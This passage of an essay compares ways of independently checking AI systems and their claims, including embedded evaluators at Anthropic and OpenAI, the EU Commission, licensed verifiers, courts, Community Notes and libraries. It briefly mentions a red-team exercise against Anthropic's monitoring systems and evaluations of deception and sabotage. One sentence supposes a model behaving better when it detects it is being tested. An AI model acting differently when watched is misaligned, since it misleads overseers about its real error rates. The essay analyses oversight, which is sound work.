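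Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic partly addresses this concern, as does a three-week exercise in which, METR reports, one of its employees attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But neither shows what would happen if METR published something that badly hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident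 bank examiners, but their authority comes from law.

It is also unclear who should pay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it may not welcome findings that discourage them from using it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

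OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives some of Apollo's.

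| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| What they can see | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams can | A handful of models, including an unreleased one, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests and transcripts | Models, training records and monitoring information within an agreed scope |
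| What the company can keep out of the report | Anything in the predefined categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| What they can say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions | The conditions and limitations of their work |

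OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. It pays for the computing, but Transluce takes no fee. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report and can hear complaints about access, so at least one group other than the company's executives will see all the findings.

Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale notes that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen over time.

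EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems fair. Apollo's right to describe its limits has already been useful, because the public learned of the dispute within three weeks of the announcement.

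Evaluators' access has grown over the year. An exercise in February and March at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already gave them more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier ones had, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the companies still decide how much to give. The published scopes cover deception, sabotage and the speed of AI research, so the woman on warfarin can't use the results to decide whether to take ibuprofen. She benefits indirectly if evaluators discover that a model behaves better when there are signs it is being tested, because that would be a reason to trust its published error rates less.

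### Public authorities and licensed verifiers

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it doesn't need AI companies' money. But it tests models under voluntary agreements, and a company that can refuse a parliamentary committee can presumably refuse the institute too. The institute is also part of a government that wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

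The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the Commission better access than any invited evaluator has, but it must protect trade secrets when it publishes. The rules mainly concern documentation, copyright and serious risks, so a false answer about a drug doesn't by itself break them. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to say whether the Commission has enough specialists to use them well. Developers could influence the Commission by lobbying, or by hiring the few people who understand their models.

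In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each AI developer to buy the services of one. They expect competition between the regulators to produce better methods than a ministry would. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

The obvious danger is that developers will pick the most lenient verifier. Suppose each verifier independently has an 80% chance of rejecting an unsafe product, and a developer can try three of them in secret. The chance that at least one accepts the product is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

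Pollution audits in India suggest a way to make AI audits more truthful. Industrial plants in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. AI is harder to audit than pollution, because nobody can simply repeat a measurement if experts disagree about what to measure. But paying auditors from a levy on developers and assigning them at random would remove much of their incentive to please the developers.

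SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed giving developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits over harm. If that defence were too strong, liability would give developers less reason to keep improving their systems.

### Courts, professional bodies and fact-checkers

Courts do well on independence. They can order a company to produce evidence, and they usually publish their reasons. But they are slow, and a case needs someone who can afford to bring it. The Munich publishers got their ruling nearly four months after they first complained to Google, and it still isn't final. Such a ruling mainly helps later users, by making the company more careful.

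Professional regulators enforce the duty of lawyers and doctors to check what they sign. Members' fees usually fund these regulators, which protects them from the influence of AI companies but not from that of their own profession. They could also spread information about AI mistakes. France's medicines agency had only eight reports of harm from AI advice when it issued its warning, although pharmacists must often come across bad chatbot answers. If pharmacists' regulators asked members to report these to a shared public list, other pharmacists could learn of a mistake within days of one noticing it.

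Professional fact-checkers investigate claims that are already spreading. They publish freely and explain their evidence, but they can check only a small fraction of what people read, and they rarely see the answers a chatbot gives in private. Their finances are also fragile. Meta paid many of them to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, then announced in January 2025 that it was ending the programme in the United States. Losing a customer that large can reduce a country's capacity to check, even if the customer disputes none of the verdicts.

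### Notes that need agreement between opponents

Meta's replacement was a system like Community Notes on X, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. X attaches a note to a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The program infers their viewpoints from their earlier ratings, without asking about their politics. It fits each rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, to the formula

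rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful people find note *n* whatever their viewpoint. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is positive if the note leans toward the rater's viewpoint and negative if it leans the other way. The main requirement for publication is an *i*ₙ of at least about 0.4.

Suppose 80 raters from one side and 20 from the other rate two notes. All 80 on the larger side find note A helpful, but only 4 of the 20 on the smaller side do. Note B gets 70% approval on both sides. A simple count puts A ahead, 84% to 70%. But a rater midway between the two sides would be expected to approve of A only 60% of the time, the average of 100% and 20%, and of B 70% of the time, so B ranks higher on this measure.

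Community notes seem to work when they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that a note cut later reposts by about 46% and likes by about 44%. The reductions over a post's whole life were only about 12% and 13%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas also reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes had never reached the public.

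In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, while people still rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li et al., 2025) argues for this division of work but warns that AI writers could produce persuasive, inaccurate notes and more drafts than volunteers can rate. AI can therefore produce a first draft sooner without helping raters agree sooner. If raters use AI to decide which notes are helpful, they may also repeat the AI writer's mistakes.

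Agreement across political lines shows that a note isn't merely partisan, but the raters may still know no pharmacology. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring. However, the company can change the rule or end the programme, and organised groups can try to pass as opponents who agree. The method is also hard to transfer to chatbots, because thousands of people can see one post and the note under it, while the woman's answer exists only in her own conversation.

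### A conference with twice as many papers

Scientific journals and conferences have long checked other people's claims, but AI-written papers that take little effort to produce now threaten to overwhelm them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because its committee thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

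The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 had 1,665. If every paper gets three eight-hour reviews, the work rises from about 19,000 hours to 40,000, and the reviewers are mostly unpaid. The cap doesn't prevent this, since 333 people writing alone could reach 1,665 by submitting five papers each. It might have kept the number from rising further, but nobody can tell without knowing how many papers people would have sent without the cap.

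The videos make better use of reviewers' time. Watching all 1,665 at ten minutes each would take 278 hours, less than 1% of the reviewing time. A good video is evidence that at least one author understands the paper, though an author could read out an AI-written script. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Understanding a proof doesn't make it correct, so the videos work best alongside a proof checker such as Lean.

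On the other tests, STOC's record is mixed. Reviewers can read the whole paper, but many know the authors or compete with them. Public submissions reach readers before anyone has reviewed them, but they also let outsiders find mistakes that the committee might miss. The general idea could help elsewhere. For example, a hospital could require a doctor to explain an AI recommendation to a colleague before acting on it. It is much harder to explain a recommendation without reading it than to tick a box without reading it.

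### Libraries and schools

Schools and libraries can reach people before they need to check anything. Wineburg and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested six 50-minute lessons in American high schools. The lessons taught students to leave an unfamiliar page and look for information about it in other sources. Students who took them improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. This skill would probably help people judge the links under an AI answer, at least when the other sources don't come from the same model.

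*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper in the philosophy of science, is more sceptical of such education. It argues that we can't measure how well the education works without first agreeing on what counts as misinformation, and that people disagree most about politically important cases. It also argues that putting the whole responsibility on citizens would overburden them. Both points are reasonable, but they count against relying on schools alone, and they hardly apply to a page that misquotes a leaflet.

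Libraries, unlike lessons, give people somebody to ask. Public libraries could do for everyone what the Kenyan law firm's librarian did for its staff, and could pay for databases that individuals can't afford. Local or national governments would have to fund this, and they could also influence what libraries stock and what schools teach. Opening hours are another limit, since a library that is closed on Sunday can't help someone check advice about a headache that day.

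### Proposals that nobody has tried at scale

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, has sketched several tools. "Community notes for everything" would flag misleading content wherever people read it, and another tool would highlight persuasive but possibly misleading language. Users could also look up anyone's record of accuracy, trace a claim back to its origin, and compare AI models using tests of their honesty. Forethought warns that people may trust such tools too much or too little, because it is hard to define what makes one good. An early but mediocre tool could win people's trust and then be hard to replace.

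Public records of accuracy would give everyone access to track records, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that several sets of expert ratings of news sites largely matched, which is some evidence that raters can agree. But a source can improve its score by making easy claims. If it gets 99% of 900 easy claims right and 60% of 100 hard ones, its overall record is 95%. A useful record would have to score each subject and level of difficulty separately, which costs more. Subscribers, charities or the state could pay, and each would have some influence over which claims count. The rated sources would also have a strong reason to pressure whoever kept the scores.

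Provenance tools attach a signed record to a picture, video or text that says where it came from and who has changed it. Camera makers and software companies already pay for some of this, so they also decide who can issue a trusted signature. Forethought thinks the technique favours honest users because provenance is hard to fake. It is easier to remove, however. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only one told users that the video wasn't real. For chatbot answers, the useful version would link each claim to a passage in a named document. It would show the woman that the advice came from a leaflet and not a forum, though it couldn't show that the leaflet was right.

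Publicly funded testing would avoid a lot of repeated work. If 100 hospitals each had a pharmacist spend nearly 17 hours a week reviewing AI answers, the total would be nearly 1,700 hours a week. A public laboratory could do the work once and publish the results for hospitals and patients. The results wouldn't fully apply to every hospital, because each connects the model to different software. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, made this point at a conference covered by EconoTimes, and added that a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one. Universities would also need public computing to test large models, and the United States has offered researchers some through a pilot scheme since 2024. Governments would pay for both the laboratory and the computing, so they could cut the budget of a laboratory whose findings they disliked.

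Legal protection for researchers costs much less. Companies' terms can forbid the tests that would reveal a fault, and a researcher who runs them anyway may lose her account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to punish research done in good faith. There is a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith research under the main anti-hacking law. The developers' promise would be weak if each of them could decide what counts as good faith, so an outside body should decide. The promise would also protect only people who already have the skill and money to run tests.

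Hantula and colleagues take their four epistemic rights from the Finnish communication scholar Hannu Nieminen, who holds that democracies should treat information and understanding as civic rights. Their memo is meant to help public bodies, schools, the media and companies see how they could protect these rights. Sitra has also started an experiment in which citizens write a code of conduct for AI.

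A right is useful to the woman on warfarin only if somebody has a duty to fulfil it. The right to "relevant and truthful information" about AI could require a pharmacy chain to publish its chatbot's error rate on drug interactions, and the right to skills could require a town to fund its library. But the rights as stated barely specify who would pay or which court would enforce them, and a government could use a loosely worded right to truthful information to suppress claims it disliked. There is no evidence yet that adopting the four rights makes people better at checking.

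A commenter on Forethought's essay agrees that AI can do much of the clerical work of tracing claims, but thinks the bigger task may be to get people to want accurate beliefs, because people who feel threatened often use claims to show loyalty to their group. If so, all these proposals face a difficulty, since better tools would mostly help people who already check. That would still be useful, because a few careful users can report a mistake that affects everyone.

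### Does a new checker only move the dependence?

Someone who believes METR's report instead of Anthropic's is still taking somebody's word. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem that makes this worse. To know that a checking process is reliable, we need to know that the claims it marks as false are false, but to know that, we need a reliable process. The paper applies this argument mainly to platforms that use AI to delete or demote misinformation. Having the AI follow expert consensus doesn't solve the problem, because experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, change their minds, or reach a consensus by overlooking those who object.

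The paper proposes having many checkers that can challenge one another. It distinguishes experts' trust in each other's work from the public's trust in experts. The public's trust depends on intermediaries such as journalists, podcasters and civic groups, who specialise in explaining research to particular audiences. AI would be one intermediary among many. No single checker would have the last word, and each would have rivals with a reason to look for its mistakes.

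This doesn't end the woman's dependence, but it can let her switch to another source and let someone who knows more than she does object on her behalf. But three checkers that all rely on the same redacted report are little better than one, so checkers need separate evidence and separate funders. A dozen evaluators that all depend on AI companies for money and evidence could easily share a blind spot.

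Contestation can also do harm. The paper acknowledges that open debate sometimes converts a majority from a true belief to a false one. It also assumes that specialised intermediaries are generally good, which it calls plausible but does not show. A loud dispute about a settled question, such as whether vaccines kill large numbers of people, can make the question look open. Debate is also slow. It suits questions about the minimum wage or what a hallucination test should count, but someone with a headache and a box of ibuprofen does better with one pharmacist who is answerable for the advice, as long as others can challenge what pharmacists learn.

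The table applies the five tests to each arrangement. The entries for proposals are predictions.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Money and skill | Freedom to publish | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Partial; the company can end it | Good at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Skilled but few; no settled funding | Conclusions yes, much of the evidence no | Too late for a single answer |
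| Government institutes | From companies, mostly; from ministers, less | Voluntary | Public budget | Depends on agreements and ministers | Sometimes before release |
| European Commission | Strong, despite lobbying | Can compel it | Untested | Must protect trade secrets | Slow |
| Licensed private verifiers (proposed) | Weak if developers choose them, better with a random draw | Depends on the licence | Fees or a levy | Depends on the licence | Could come before release |
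| Courts | Strong | Can order disclosure | Lawsuits are expensive | Strong | Months or years |
| Professional regulators | From AI companies, yes; from the profession, less | Members' work, not models | Members' fees | Usually good for discipline cases | Mostly after harm |
| Conferences such as STOC | Reviewers know the authors | Whole paper | Unpaid and overloaded | Submissions are public | Early to read, slow to review |
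| Fact-checkers | Depends on the funder | Public claims only | Skilled but fragile | Strong | Hours or days |
| Crowd-written notes | The platform controls the rule | Public posts only | Free volunteers of mixed skill | Only if opponents agree | Often after most sharing |
| Libraries and schools | Depends on local and national government | Published sources | Public budgets | Good | Lessons come early; librarians have opening hours |
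| Public accuracy records (proposed) | Depends on who keeps them | Public claims | Expensive to do well | Good, with legal risk | Immediate |
| Provenance tools | Industry sets the standards | Origin, not truth | Industry pays | Platforms may remove the record | Immediate if it survives |
| Public testing and computing | From companies, yes; from government, less | Needs weights or a developer's consent | Public budget | Good if the law protects it | Good for common questions |
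| Legal protection for researchers (proposed) | Strong if an outside body judges good faith | Ordinary users' access | Costs little, but funds nobody | Strong | Depends on the researcher |
| Epistemic rights (proposed) | Depends on who enforces them | Could require disclosure | No funder named | Strong in principle | Indirect |
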